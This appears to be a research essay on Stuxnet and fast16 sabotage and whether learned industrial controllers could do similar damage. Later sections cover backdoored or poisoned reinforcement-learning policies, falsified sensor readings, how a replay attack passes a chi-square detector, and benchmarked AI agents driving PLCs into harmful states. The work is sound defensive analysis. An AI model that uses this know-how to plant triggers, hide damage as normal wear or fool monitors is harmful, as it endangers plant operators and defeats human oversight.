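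By the dates given by the journalists who have traced the operation, the malware also arrived too late to have caused the plant's excess feed use in 2007. Natanz began enriching that February and used too much feed for most of the year, starting in the spring or summer. The malware arrived only in the autumn, and it then had to wait until at least one cascade had run for more than 35 days. It is more likely to have caused the fall in output per centrifuge in late 2008 and early 2009, because it could have been active by then. Even so, the early version may have destroyed several hundred centrifuges or none.

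### A range, and the records that would narrow it

The later version of Stuxnet most likely destroyed between 350 and 900 centrifuges. The upper figure applies if Iran removed 1,000 machines, all of them were broken, and about 100 to 150 would have failed anyway. The lower figure applies if only half of the 1,000 were broken and the same number would have failed anyway. The total could be as high as 1,650 if Iran replaced every centrifuge in the 11 cascades because all of them had failed, or close to zero if a bad batch of parts was to blame.

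Confidence in this range should be low because it depends on an estimate of how many centrifuges were removed and a guess about how many of those were broken. It is safer to conclude that Stuxnet broke some centrifuges at Natanz, though the evidence for even that is circumstantial.

The IAEA could narrow the range without Iran's help. If it kept its camera recordings and its notes on the machines that workers lined up for inspection, it could publish how many centrifuges left the plant each week. That count would replace the estimate of 1,000, but it wouldn't show why the centrifuges were removed.

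Iran could determine the cause if it kept the records of its Cascade Protection System, which the later version didn't tamper with. They might show the minute each centrifuge was isolated. The rotor-speed attack was active for only 65 minutes in every 53 days. At a failure rate of 10 percent a year, six cascades would lose a centrifuge during those minutes by chance about once in 12 years. If the records showed dozens of isolations within a quarter of an hour, and another group about four weeks later, the attack almost certainly caused them. Scattered failures would be harder to interpret, because a rotor that an attack had only weakened might break days later. Iran would then need the broken rotors, or copies of the programs from its S7-315 controllers, which would at least show how many controllers Stuxnet had infected.

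## In what sense did the sabotage stay within an envelope?

Stuxnet stayed within the envelope of commands that the equipment at Natanz accepted, but it was designed to push the centrifuges beyond the speeds and pressures they could safely bear. Analysts disagree about whether it was also meant to keep the number of breakages within what the operators considered normal.

### The three envelopes

The command envelope is the set of commands that the control equipment will carry out. An engineer can test whether a command belongs to this set by sending it and checking whether the equipment carries it out.

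A machine's process envelope is the range of physical conditions its design allows. For a centrifuge, these conditions include speed, gas pressure, temperature and vibration.

The failure envelope is the rate and kind of breakdowns that operators consider normal. It depends on their experience, so it can widen if a plant runs badly for years.

An action can be inside one envelope and outside another. At Natanz, closing the valves of one vibrating centrifuge was inside all three envelopes, but using the same command on 110 healthy centrifuges could raise the pressure in the rest of the cascade to a dangerous level.

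| Attack | Command envelope | Process envelope | Failure envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valve attack | Inside | Outside if the pressure came near five times normal | Inside if rotors broke gradually, outside if many broke in one attack |
| Speed-up | Inside, but only because Stuxnet could raise the speed limit | Outside, even if the rotors fell well short of 1,410 Hz | Outside if it caused most of the roughly 1,000 removals |
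| Slowdown | Inside | Every speed inside, but perhaps not the repeated crossings of critical speeds | Depends on how many rotors broke together |

### Permitted commands and a limit that moved

Langner divides the attack into three layers: Windows computers that spread the malware, controllers that manipulated the process, and machinery that suffered the damage. Only the controllers' commands to the machinery stayed within an envelope. McDonald and colleagues found that even version 0.5 exploited a flaw in Siemens's Step 7 software to reach the controllers. Later versions also exploited flaws in Windows.

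Inside the controllers, Stuxnet used ordinary product features. Langner concludes that the worst vulnerabilities in industrial control "are not bugs, they are features". A manufacturer can fix a bug quickly, but changing a feature that plants rely on may take years.

The speed-up is a hard case for the definition, because Stuxnet had to raise the converters' maximum frequency before they would run the motors at 1,410 Hz. That frequency was outside the command envelope if the envelope includes only what the converters would do with the engineers' settings, but inside it if the envelope includes everything a controller could make them do through a series of accepted commands.

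The wider definition describes the equipment better, because the converter also accepted commands to change the maximum. But it makes the label less informative. The speed-up stayed within the command envelope because nobody had locked the limit, so we can't infer from this whether the attackers showed restraint. Converters with a password-protected speed limit of the kind Pentzin describes would have rejected the same command.

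The slowdown doesn't raise this problem. Stuxnet lowered the maximum to 2 Hz, but requesting about 0.2 percent of the original maximum would have produced the same speed.

If Langner is right about the false calibration of the pressure sensors, the valve attack bypassed a limit without changing it. The pressure controllers would still have been set to open the exhaust valves at the same pressure, but the sensor readings would never have reached it.

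### Beyond what the machines could bear

McDonald and colleagues write that Stuxnet made machinery operate "outside of their safe or normal performance envelope". The process envelope is the safe range, which differs from the normal range. Iran often ran the IR-1 at 1,007 Hz, so its nominal speed of 1,064 Hz was above normal practice but still safe.

The speed-up would have taken the rotors out of that range even at 0.35 Hz per second, the slower of the two ramp rates that fit the code. Glaser's limit for aluminium rotors, about 350 metres per second, corresponds to roughly 1,115 Hz in an IR-1. At the slower rate, a rotor starting at 1,064 Hz would have passed this limit after about two and a half minutes, and one starting at 1,007 Hz after about five. Either would have spent at least the last ten minutes of the attack above it. This assumes that the motors were strong enough to follow the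 converters, but not that the rotors ever reached 1,410 Hz.

The valve attack is less certain to have left the process envelope. Five times normal pressure would have been outside it, but the code stopped waiting after about two hours even if the pressure had not risen that far, and no public record shows how high the pressure went.

The slowdown is harder to judge because a rotor passes through every speed between 1,064 Hz and 2 Hz whenever operators stop it. A list of safe speeds would include them all, even though a rotor can break if it stays at a critical speed it could cross briefly without harm. The process envelope must therefore also limit how slowly and how often the rotor crosses each critical speed. The safe stopping procedure that Albright describes sets a limit of this kind, with pauses for the rotor to stabilise, whereas Stuxnet commanded the whole slowdown at once.

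Langner nevertheless expects that the converters slowed the rotors smoothly, as they would when shutting down a faulty centrifuge. If so, each crossing was ordinary, and the harm came from repeating it. He calls the effect "not deterministic", meaning that a given rotor might or might not break.

Suppose a rotor has one critical speed and a 1 percent chance of breaking each time it crosses it. (These numbers are only an illustration.) A slowdown every 53 days adds about 14 crossings a year, so the chance that the rotor breaks during at least one of them is

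1 − 0.99¹⁴ ≈ 13%

Up to 10 percent of IR-1 centrifuges normally failed each year, and the slowdowns would roughly double that rate. An engineer who checked each slowdown separately against the machine's limits might find nothing wrong.

### How many breakages would seem normal?

Natanz might have tolerated a doubled annual failure rate, but these failures would not have been spread over the year. With the same 1 percent chance of breakage, a slowdown that hit six cascades together would break about 20 of their 984 centrifuges within an hour, whereas six cascades normally lost about eight a month. The failure envelope therefore has to specify a period of time as well as a number of failures.

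If failures are independent and average eight a month, 14 or more will occur in about one month out of 30. An attacker could therefore break six extra centrifuges in a month, at scattered times, without producing a total that operators had never seen. But if the attacker did this every month, the annual total would be about 168 instead of 96. Chance alone would rarely move the normal total of 96 by more than 20, so good records would reveal the change.

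This limits how much damage an attacker can do while staying inside the failure envelope. Six extra breakages a month would amount to about 7 percent of the centrifuges in six cascades over a year, and Iran could easily replace them. An attacker could do more damage unnoticed only if the operators had a poor idea of their plant's normal failure rate. This may have been true at Natanz, since up to 20 percent of its centrifuges had crashed in its first phase.

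The removal of about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010 is much harder to fit inside the envelope. Albright and colleagues wrote that this level of breakage "exceeded expectations" even for the IR-1. If most of the removed machines were broken, the breakage rate was clearly outside the failure envelope.

The kind of failure may still have been within the envelope, since bad parts could also break many rotors. An attack can therefore remain deniable even after the damage no longer looks routine.

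Langner's account of the later version fits deniable damage better than routine damage. He thinks several rotors very likely crashed in an attack, and he expects that the operators wondered why so many broke at once. He compares this to "chasing a demon in the machine". His description of the valve attack is a better fit for ordinary-looking failures.

### Did the designers want so little damage?

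Langner calls Stuxnet a "low-yield weapon" and argues that its makers could have caused a catastrophe but chose to shorten the centrifuges' lives. His evidence includes Iran's stock of spare machines, the working protection system and the short attacks about a month apart.

Langner says Iran kept at least 50 percent of its centrifuges as spares between 2008 and 2010. He estimates that destroying every running machine at once would therefore have delayed Iran no longer than the gradual damage did. His argument is about what a sensible attacker would have wanted, and it could also support the opposite conclusion, since breaking only a few centrifuges would hardly matter to a plant with thousands in reserve.

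The stock figures also fit the later version better than the early one. Version 0.5 existed by November 2007, and the Institute for Science and International Security notes that Iran was still setting up its first module in late 2007. Yet the valve attack in version 0.5 shows the clearest signs of restraint.

The fact that the protection system was left working is weaker evidence that the attackers meant to limit the damage, since switching it off would have taken extra work. The length of the attacks doesn't show much either, because 15 minutes at close to the breaking speed may be enough to destroy a rotor. The wait of about a month between attacks is better evidence, since the equipment didn't require such a long wait. But if each of about 14 attacks a year broke 5 percent of the surviving centrifuges, about half would be gone after a year unless Iran replaced them. The schedule therefore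 supports the view that the attackers meant to limit the damage from each attack, but not that they meant to limit the total.

Stuxnet's makers also had little control over the total damage. Langner points out that they could not call off the attack, because the malware could not remove its code from an infected controller. They had to choose how strong to make the attack in advance, without knowing how many rotors it would break. This gave them a reason to be cautious, but it also meant that the damage could be much higher or lower than they intended. Langner accepts that Stuxnet could have caused catastrophic damage by accident.

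Other analysts had already considered whether Stuxnet was meant to do only limited damage. In December 2010, Albright and colleagues wrote that Stuxnet had failed if its makers wanted to destroy all the centrifuges at Natanz, but might have succeeded for a while if they wanted to break a limited number and avoid detection. The Institute took a similar view of the valve attack in February 2013, nine months before Langner's report. In 2026, Zero Day stated, without giving a source, that Stuxnet was meant to cause gradual damage and allow more time for negotiations with Iran.

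There are at least three alternatives to Langner's explanation:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The makers preferred limited damage | Short, repeated attacks, and a slowdown that would be unnecessary if the speed-up destroyed everything | The later version strained all 164 centrifuges in a cascade |
| They were afraid of discovery | False readings, long waits and many error checks | The later version was easier to notice |
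| Technical limits held them back | The missing code for the protection system, and the time rotors need to change speed | The code waited about a month between attacks without any technical need |
| They wanted more damage than they achieved | The switch to a method that affected more centrifuges, and a top speed close to breaking | The slowdown, and the long waits between attacks |

A preference for limited damage and a fear of discovery would have led to much the same design for the early version, so its code is not evidence for one motive over the other. With the later version, the makers probably wanted to break more centrifuges and accepted a greater risk of discovery, but they still spread the damage over months.

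Langner also argues that Stuxnet's makers can't have been very disappointed with the results, because officials were eager to tell Sanger about the operation. Their eagerness is weak evidence, since officials have reason to present even a disappointing operation as a success.

### fast16: damage without a broken machine

SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes sabotage malware from 2005 that altered engineering calculations and sent no commands to equipment. The malware installed a driver, a program that works at the level of the operating system, on Windows computers. When a computer loaded certain engineering programs, the driver changed their instructions in memory, so that they still ran but produced some wrong results.

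Because fast16 could copy itself to other machines on the same network, an engineer who checked a calculation by repeating it on another computer would probably have got the same wrong answer. SentinelOne thought small but systematic errors could slow research or cause engineered systems to fail.

Zero Day treats fast16 and Stuxnet as contemporaries because the recovered components of fast16 date from mid-2005, only a few months before Stuxnet's makers registered the addresses of its command servers. SentinelOne dates fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet, but this comparison ignores the early version of Stuxnet.

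Analysts initially knew how fast16 changed numbers but not what the numbers represented. Reversemode's *Inside Fast16's Physics Sabotage Engine*, published within days of SentinelOne's report, found that the code left values below a certain point unchanged and distorted those above it. Reversemode guessed that this might make a material seem stronger than it was, so that something built from it would fail early.

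In May, Symantec's *Fast16* identified two of the target programs as LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, which engineers use to simulate crashes and explosions. fast16 changed results only in simulations of high explosives, where it reduced the calculated pressures. Symantec concluded that fast16's makers wanted to disrupt nuclear weapons research.

The intended effect on the engineers is less clear. Zero Day, drawing on interviews with Symantec's researchers and Albright, says the aim was to make successful simulations look like failures, so that engineers would waste time on problems that did not exist. Albright strongly doubts that the false results would have reached real systems and caused an accident. But according to Symantec's published analysis, the results may have shown a false failure, a false success or just an anomaly. In Symantec's own test, the tampering made the simulated material compress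 more than it should have, so lower pressure figures don't by themselves establish that engineers saw a failure.

fast16 controlled no machinery, so the command and process envelopes don't apply to it. The failure envelope does, if it includes failed designs as well as broken machines. Researchers expect many simulations of a difficult design to fail. According to Zero Day, Iran's weapons programme already had design problems before it was halted in 2003, so further bad results would not necessarily have pointed to sabotage.

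The size of the errors would have affected whether engineers noticed them. Albright thinks engineers would probably not have found a reduction of 1 to 5 percent unusual. But Symantec found much larger reductions. One routine cut some values to a tenth, and Symantec says an expert might have noticed that the results were inconsistent with each other.

Some users may have noticed fast16's effects. Its makers seem to have added support for an older version of the simulation software after covering a newer one, and Symantec suggests that users may have gone back to the older version when they saw strange results. If so, they suspected the software but may not have suspected sabotage, much as operators at Natanz could have blamed bad parts.

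The fast16 case extends the idea of deniable damage to sabotage that breaks nothing. Stuxnet used false readings to hide damage to centrifuges, but the broken rotors remained as evidence. With fast16, the false results themselves would have done the damage, by wasting the victims' work and perhaps leading them to reject good designs. Investigators would have no broken parts to count, and even the victims might not know how much time they had lost.

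It is also unclear whether fast16 succeeded. Albright thinks Iran was the target but does not rule out North Korea or Syria. The main sign that anyone used fast16 is an instruction in a leaked US National Security Agency tool for the agency's operators to ignore it if they found it on a computer. No victim has publicly described a calculation that fast16 falsified.

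## Could a learned controller do the same kind of damage?

A learned controller could damage a machine through permitted commands, as Stuxnet did, if someone tampered with the controller or its designers trained it towards the wrong goal. Recent experiments with tampered controllers have measured crashes, lost output and low scores, but not damage to industrial equipment. The risk from a badly chosen goal is easy to show in theory, and simulations provide some evidence of it.

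### Where learned controllers run today

A learned controller gets its rule for turning measurements into commands from training instead of from an engineer. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, a formula scores the results, and training adjusts the program to raise its total score. Engineers call the score the reward and the resulting rule the policy. Trial and error on a real plant could be dangerous, so the trials usually take place in a simulator, or the program learns from logs of past operation.

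A learned controller has run part of a Japanese chemical plant for more than four years, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article sponsored by the controller's supplier, Yokogawa. It sets two distillation-column valves that operators used to adjust about every 15 minutes. Engineers trained it on a simulator, and operators then entered its recommendations by hand for six months before letting it act alone. It works within rule-based limits, the plant's alarms and automatic shut-offs remain active, and operators can switch it off. Yokogawa (2023) called the controller's formal adoption a world first.

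Data centres use learned controllers for cooling. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* describes how Google's system, which only made recommendations in 2016, later took direct control. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,000 hours of tests in which a policy controlled fan speeds and water valves in a commercial data centre. In June 2026, the vendor FLUIX AI announced that a customer would keep FLUIX's system in continuous control of cooling, within limits that operators approve. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) confirms that such systems are spreading but warns that their reported energy savings are not always comparable.

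*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that controls the heat sources in a factory heating network. Every three minutes it chooses which ones to run, and its choices overwrite those of the PLC's usual program. If the temperature in a storage tank leaves a fixed range, the usual program takes over again. The PLC's own routines always operate the individual pumps and valves.

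Other systems are at an earlier stage. WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization* describes a product that could control chemical dosing, pumping and aeration in water plants, with operators able to take over manually. In *From Data to Valves*, Ali, Rehman and colleagues (2026) connected a policy to 104 cooling units in hotels, but the policy only records the valve positions it would choose. In *Degradation-Aware Frequency Regulation of a Heterogeneous Battery Fleet via Reinforcement Learning*, Srinivasa, Deulkar and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to divide power-grid frequency regulation among batteries, but tested it only in simulation.

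### Stuxnet's five elements

Stuxnet combined five things that a learned controller may or may not have:

| Element | Stuxnet | Learned controller as designed | What an attacker could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority over equipment | All the infected PLC's commands, and the converters' speed limits | Yes, usually over a few valves, fans or settings | Power to change the limits, but only with further access |
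| Knowledge of what causes harm | Written into the code | Mostly missing | A policy trained to cause harm |
| Trigger | Weeks of steady running | Missing | A hidden trigger |
| False feedback | Recorded or frozen readings | Missing | False measurements |
| Damage that resembles wear | Broken rotors at a plant used to them | Possible if the reward ignores wear | Possible, but not yet shown |

Stuxnet could also raise the limit on rotor speed, which widens the difference in authority. The policy in the factory heating network can only turn each heat source off or run it at one of two preset temperatures, and it cannot change the limits at which control returns to the usual program. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) similarly describes a policy that adjusts airflow while the permitted range of temperature and humidity stays fixed. Such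 limits would stop an attack like Stuxnet's speed-up, but they would do less against one like the slowdown, in which every speed was permitted and the harm came from repetition.

### How an attacker could change a policy

An attacker who alters the training data can change the policy that training produces. Engineers would probably reject a policy that always performed badly, so the attacker would more likely aim for a backdoor. A policy with a backdoor behaves normally until a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its measurements.

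An attacker could also tamper with the simulator. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) presents an attack that plants a backdoor this way without changing or even reading the rewards, so an engineer who checked only the reward formula would find nothing wrong.

An attacker can also leave the policy unchanged and falsify the measurements it receives once it is running. The policy then responds to a situation that doesn't exist, as the protection program at Natanz did during the valve attack.

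A backdoor in a neural network could be harder to find than Stuxnet, which added its own code to the PLC. The backdoor adds no code, because it is stored in the same thousands or millions of numbers that produce the network's normal behaviour.

### What the experiments measured

In *BADControl* (2026), Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues planted backdoors in cruise control and lane-keeping systems for cars. They used two standard kinds of controller, PID and LQR, which are learned only in a limited sense because engineers write the formula and fit just a few numbers to data. The attacker altered part of that data. The resulting cruise control kept a safe distance in ordinary traffic but strongly amplified oscillations at one frequency, much as a rotor does at a critical speed. When a car further ahead sped up and slowed down at that frequency, the victim's car overreacted and hit the vehicle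 in front of it.

In simulations with gentle manoeuvres, the attack caused a crash in 33 percent of cases with PID and 78 percent with LQR. With harder acceleration and braking, it caused a crash every time. The same manoeuvres never caused a crash without the backdoor. An automated search for dangerous situations ran 30 times on each controller and found only one crash in total, so ordinary testing could easily miss the problem.

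Burbano and colleagues also tested the cruise control backdoor on two small robots moving at one metre per second. The smallest change of speed caused a collision half the time, and larger changes always did. The test shows that the trigger works on real hardware, but the researchers installed the altered controller themselves, so it does not show that an attacker could get false data past a manufacturer. The victims also had no system for detecting anomalies or taking evasive action. Burbano and colleagues expect the method to work in industrial automation but did not try it there.

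Quick, Nilsen and colleagues (2026) tested learned wind turbine controllers with false measurements in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*. The controllers turned turbines slightly out of the wind to reduce the effect of one turbine's wake on the next. The researchers trained a second program to add errors to the readings of wind, turbine direction and power. In the worst case, turbines under one controller produced 39 percent less power than turbines without such steering. Turbines under another controller, which had trained against such programs, still produced 7.9 percent more power than the unsteered turbines in that controller's own worst case.

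This was a simulation of two turbines in light, steady wind, and the attacking program had access to the true state of the farm. Quick and colleagues also tested a conventional controller that calculates the turbines' positions from a model of the wakes. False readings could at most remove its advantage, because they had set it up so that errors could not force turbines into worse positions. The vulnerability therefore depends on how a controller limits its response to bad readings, as well as on whether it is learned.

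Other experiments used simpler tasks. *UNIDOOR* (2025) reports backdoors that made policies fail every time at simulated tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) demonstrates a printed trigger on a real TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot.

The harm in these experiments was a collision, a drift out of lane, lost power or a low score. Quick and colleagues did not measure the loads on the turbines' blades or bearings, and Burbano and colleagues counted collisions without assessing the damage. The experiments show that someone can make a policy misbehave on command, but not that anyone can make it wear out a machine in a way that operators would mistake for ordinary breakdown.

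### Wear without an attacker

A controller can also do harm because its reward leaves something out. Ali and colleagues avoided one such mistake by not rewarding unusually low energy use, because a policy could have earned that reward by keeping a cooling valve shut while the room overheated. Guests would soon complain about a hot room, but wear on equipment is easier to miss.

Engineers often estimate wear with Miner's rule, which adds up how much of a part's life each kind of load has used:

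D = n₁/N₁ + n₂/N₂ + …

Here n₁ is the number of cycles of one kind that the part has been through, and N₁ is the number of those cycles that would break it on their own. The part should fail when D reaches about 1.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that a cooling fan's drive can withstand 5,000 crossings of a resonance, and that it crosses the resonance each time the fan stops or starts. Under the old control program, the fan stops and restarts 25 times a year. That makes 50 crossings a year, so the drive would take 100 years to reach its limit, and something else would fail first.

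Engineers then install a learned controller whose reward covers energy use and room temperature but not wear. During training, stopping the fan whenever the room was cool enough raised the reward, so the policy now stops it ten times a day:

| Crossings | Share of life used per year | Time until D = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 a year | 1% | 100 years |
| 2 a day | 15% | Nearly 7 years |
| 20 a day | 146% | 250 days |

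If a new drive costs €5,000, each crossing causes €1 of wear. A stop and restart therefore causes €2 of wear to save €0.40 of electricity. In 250 days the controller saves €1,000 of electricity and wears out a €5,000 drive, but its reward counts only the savings.

Each stop is an ordinary command, and the drive can bear thousands of them, so a limit on single commands would not prevent the damage. For example, Ali and colleagues let their policy move a valve by at most 10 percentage points every five minutes. That limit alone would still allow the valve to open and close fully 14 times a day, although another rule makes the valve hold its position for a while.

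The damage also remains after the cause is removed. If engineers restored the old program after 100 days, the drive would already have lost 40 percent of its life, though its speed and temperature might look normal. Miner's rule may underestimate the damage, because it assumes that every crossing does the same harm, while a drive that is already slightly damaged may vibrate more on the next crossing.

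Whether this would pass for normal wear depends on when such drives normally fail. Drives that usually last for decades would attract attention if they failed after 250 days. At two crossings a day they would last nearly seven years, and maintenance staff might put the failures down to bad luck or a poor product.

### Do real controllers ignore wear?

Many learned controllers, at least in research, leave equipment wear out of their objectives. Ahmed, Dixit and Brusey write in *Learning to Modulate, Not to Cycle* (2026) that learned controllers for buildings typically consider only energy cost and comfort. Srinivasa and colleagues write that most earlier learned controllers for batteries ignored wear or simplified it. Zhan and colleagues used a reward for data-centre cooling that covers temperature, fan speed and valve opening, but not how often the fan speed or valve opening changes.

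Nothing suggests that the data-centre policy wore out its equipment, and it broke no safety or operating limits. But 2,000 hours is only 83 days, and in the fan example the drive would still be running after that time, with a third of its life used up.

One reason for leaving wear out of the reward is that it can be hard to score. A battery's wear depends on how deeply it discharges in each cycle, but training needs a reward at every step, before the final depth is known. Srinivasa and colleagues used a substitute reward that favours shallow cycles. They then added up the damage from each completed cycle, much as Miner's rule does, and found less wear than with the other methods they tested.

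Including wear in the reward doesn't guarantee a good result. Ahmed and colleagues trained two policies for a heat pump with different learning methods but the same reward, which subtracted €0.0133 for each compressor start. They got this figure by dividing the cost of a new compressor, about €2,000, by a rated life of about 150,000 starts. In simulation, one policy never switched the compressor off, and the other started it up to four times as often as the standard controller.

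Even at its highest rate of 4.29 starts a day, the second policy would need about 96 years to use up 150,000 starts. The first policy may have avoided the penalty for wear partly because of a flaw in how the simulation counted starts. The simulation treated the compressor as running even at 0.1 percent of its capacity, while Ahmed and colleagues say that real variable-speed machines need at least 10 to 20 percent. In the milder of the two test periods, the policy's average command was only 9.8 percent, so a real heat pump would probably have had to stop and restart.

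In simulations of the factory heating network, the learned policy ran the combined heat and power units for an average of 4.4 hours at a time, compared with 15.6 hours for the rule-based program. It therefore started them about three and a half times as often for the same running time, even though its reward penalised starts. The 4.4-hour average was still above the manufacturer's minimum of three hours. In a three-day test at the factory, the averages were much closer, at 10.8 hours for the policy and 11.2 for the program. Three days is too short to measure wear, but the result shows that a simulation can overstate a problem as well as miss one.

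### No intent and no false readings

Stuxnet's makers wanted to damage centrifuges, while the designers of the cooling controller want the fan to last, even if they chose the reward badly. This difference in intent matters for detection as well as blame. Stuxnet waited a long time between attacks, which spread out the damage. An objective that ignores wear does nothing to keep breakdowns rare enough to look normal, so the damage may be obvious or hard to notice, depending on the machine.

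Unlike Stuxnet, the badly trained controller also doesn't tamper with the sensor readings. Its commands appear in the plant's records, where an engineer could count the 20 crossings a day. The fan's wear could stay hidden only because nobody was counting them, which is much easier to correct than tampering once someone suspects a problem.

The lack of a trigger also helps investigators. Breakdowns would increase after the new controller took over and decrease if engineers switched it off for long enough, apart from failures in drives that were already worn. A backdoor would not leave such a clear pattern, because the policy would behave normally most of the time.

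### Does a plant model replace stolen knowledge?

Stuxnet's designers had to find out how a secret plant worked. The owners of a learned controller give it some of this information, in the form of a plant model or years of operating records. Such a model describes normal temperatures and pressures and how they respond to commands. The controller's outputs already go to the right valves and motors, so it doesn't need to check labels to find its target. An attacker who stole the model could avoid some of the spying that Stuxnet required.

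But a model of normal operation may contain little about failure. Zhan and colleagues note that data-centre records cover a narrow range of conditions because conventional controllers produced them. A model trained only on centrifuges running between 1,007 and 1,064 Hz would likewise have no data on what happens at 1,410 Hz. It could be badly wrong about that speed and might not represent breakage at all.

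A model can get cause and effect wrong even within the normal range. Ali and colleagues created one from building records in which hot rooms and open valves occurred together, because the existing controller opened the valves when rooms got hot. For some units, the model reproduced this pattern instead of learning that opening the valve cools the room. They abandoned the model and now train directly on the recorded data.

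A carefully built simulator can still differ from the plant. Lademann and colleagues adjusted theirs until it matched two days of measured electricity and gas use to within about 6 percent. In that simulator, the learned policy had lower operating costs than the rule-based program, but in the factory its costs were slightly higher and it kept the heat supply further below the target temperature. A model that predicts energy use this well may still be unable to predict when a bearing will crack.

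The argument is stronger for plants where machines often fail. Records from Natanz would have included many rotor failures, and a model trained on those records might have learned which conditions came before a crash. Engineers can also build known failure limits into a simulator. Either would give an attacker some of the knowledge that Stuxnet's makers may have gained by breaking centrifuges in tests.

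An attacker might also discover harmful states by experiment. *PLCBench* (2026) tests AI agents that have access to a PLC, a general description of the process and some live measurements, but no equations for the plant. Some agents held a process in a harmful state for 30 seconds. According to *PLCBench*, access alone doesn't guarantee physical harm, because the plant's protection and the interactions between its parts can prevent it. The agents were attacking controllers rather than acting as them, and the test measured the state of the process rather than wear.

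A plant model therefore supplies part of what Stuxnet's makers had to learn, mainly the plant's layout and normal behaviour. To cause a particular kind of damage, an attacker still has to know what breaks the machine. A badly trained controller can cause damage without this knowledge, because stopping a fan too often wears out its drive whether or not the plant model includes wear.

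## Which defences would have exposed or stopped the attacks, and do they carry over?

The best defence against either version of Stuxnet would have been simple equipment that the infected controllers could not reach, such as a separately wired pressure gauge or speed limiter. The same equipment would restrain a learned controller that someone had tampered with. It would help less if the controller had been given a badly chosen goal, because commands within the speed and pressure limits can still cause wear.

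### Antivirus software, air gaps and patches

Langner argues that the usual computer-security measures could not have stopped Stuxnet. Antivirus programs mostly searched for malware that someone had already identified, and version 0.5 looked much like an ordinary Step 7 project. An air gap, which separates a plant from outside networks, didn't help because contractors brought their laptops into the plant.

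Patches came too late to stop the attacks. Microsoft quickly fixed the Windows flaws once they were known, but Siemens took about two years to fix one of the flaws in Step 7. In November 2013 there was still no patch to stop malware from overwriting sensor values in the PLC's memory.

Langner also doubts that network monitoring can reveal such attacks. But he writes that specialists could not have missed the traffic he recorded between an infected WinCC computer and the PLC. Monitoring might therefore have exposed the later version if Iran used WinCC and someone had examined that connection.

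For a learned controller, these measures make it harder to alter the policy after installation, but they do nothing about a backdoor introduced during training or a bad reward.

### Limits that software cannot rewrite

A password-protected speed limit would have stopped the speed-up, unless the infected laptop held the password. A separate relay that measured the frequency of the motor current would have been safer. If the relay was set to 1,100 Hz and the rotor started at 1,064 Hz, it would have acted about 100 seconds into the slower of the two possible ramps, or 10 seconds into the faster one.

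The relay would have to switch the motors to a fixed-frequency backup supply rather than cut the power, because a rotor that runs down without control may break. It would also need a lower limit, since an upper limit does not prevent the slowdown. Staff would have to release the lower limit whenever they stopped a centrifuge, preferably with a key in the cascade hall.

Iran could have countered the valve attack by wiring a pressure switch with a fixed setting directly to each exhaust valve. The switch would have opened the valve when the pressure rose too high, releasing gas into the dump system, and Iran would have lost some production instead of centrifuges. A spring-loaded relief valve like the one on a boiler would not have worked, because even five times the normal pressure was far below atmospheric pressure.

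A learned policy can't change a relay either. But a limit on wear has to count events as well as measure speeds. In the earlier example of a fan whose drive withstands 5,000 crossings of a resonance, a counter that allowed five stops a week would limit it to 520 a year. The drive would then last nearly ten years instead of 250 days.

### Separate protection and separate sensors

The exhaust valves at Natanz had their own sensors and pressure controllers, separate from the S7-417. If Langner is right about the false calibration, a data link to the S7-417 made this separation useless. He also thinks Iran probably used a version of the S7-417 that comes in pairs, so that one can take over if the other fails. Pairing protects against broken hardware but not malware, because both controllers run the same program.

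A protection system also has to measure the right quantity. The Cascade Protection System kept working during the rotor-speed attack, but it could not stop a change of speed.

A separate measurement system costs less than a separate protection system because it only has to warn people. A sensor clamped around a motor cable can read the frequency of the current without any connection to the PLC or converter. One sensor per cascade would have exposed the later version of the attack, because all 164 motors received the same command. A microphone in the hall might also have been enough to expose it.

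Motor frequency would not have revealed the valve attack, and nobody has published how much the extra gas would have increased the load on the motors. The plant's vibration sensors did not help either, because their signals went through the infected S7-417. A dial pressure gauge with no data connection, fitted to one of the partly open stages, would have given a better warning.

Separate sensors can reveal that someone is falsifying a learned controller's measurements. If the problem is a bad reward, the controller's ordinary readings are already accurate, so an extra sensor helps only if it measures something the reward leaves out, such as vibration.

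### How a replay passes a detector

Many attack detectors compare each measurement with a prediction. Take a plant with one measurement, y, and one command, u. After one time step,

y(t+1) = a·y(t) + b·u(t) + e(t)

Here a is the share of the current value that persists, b is the effect of the command, and e is a random disturbance with variance q. The detector predicts a·y(t) + b·u(t) and subtracts this from the next measurement to get the residual, r. It then calculates g = r²/q and raises an alarm when g is too large. In normal operation r equals e, so g averages 1. Engineers call this a chi-square detector.

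Suppose an attacker replays old measurements, y′. If the controller calculates each command from the current reading alone, it issues the same commands, u′, as it did during the recording. The detector predicts a·y′(t) + b·u′(t), and the residual is the old disturbance, e′(t). This has the usual variance, so g still averages 1 and alarms are no more frequent than before, whatever the real plant is doing.

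Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli analysed this problem in *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks* (2009). Their controller also uses past readings, so its predictions at first differ from those made during the recording. This difference fades in a stable system, making the detector useless, but grows in an unstable one, so the detector finds the replay on its own. CITRIS's *TRUST Security Seminar*, an abstract of a talk on this work, describes an attacker who doesn't know how the plant behaves but expects it to run steadily throughout the attack. Stuxnet's early version waited for steady running before recording.

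Stuxnet replayed a recording that lasted only 21 seconds, and real noise doesn't repeat exactly. A simple program that stored a few minutes of readings and searched for repeats could probably have detected the replay, though a longer recording would have defeated this check.

### Adding a secret signal

Mo and Sinopoli's remedy, now called physical watermarking, is to add a small random signal, φ, to each command. The detector knows φ and includes it in the prediction, so the residual in normal operation stays the same. A recording, however, contains the plant's response to an old signal, φ′. During a replay, the residual becomes

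r(t+1) = b·(φ′(t) − φ(t)) + e′(t)

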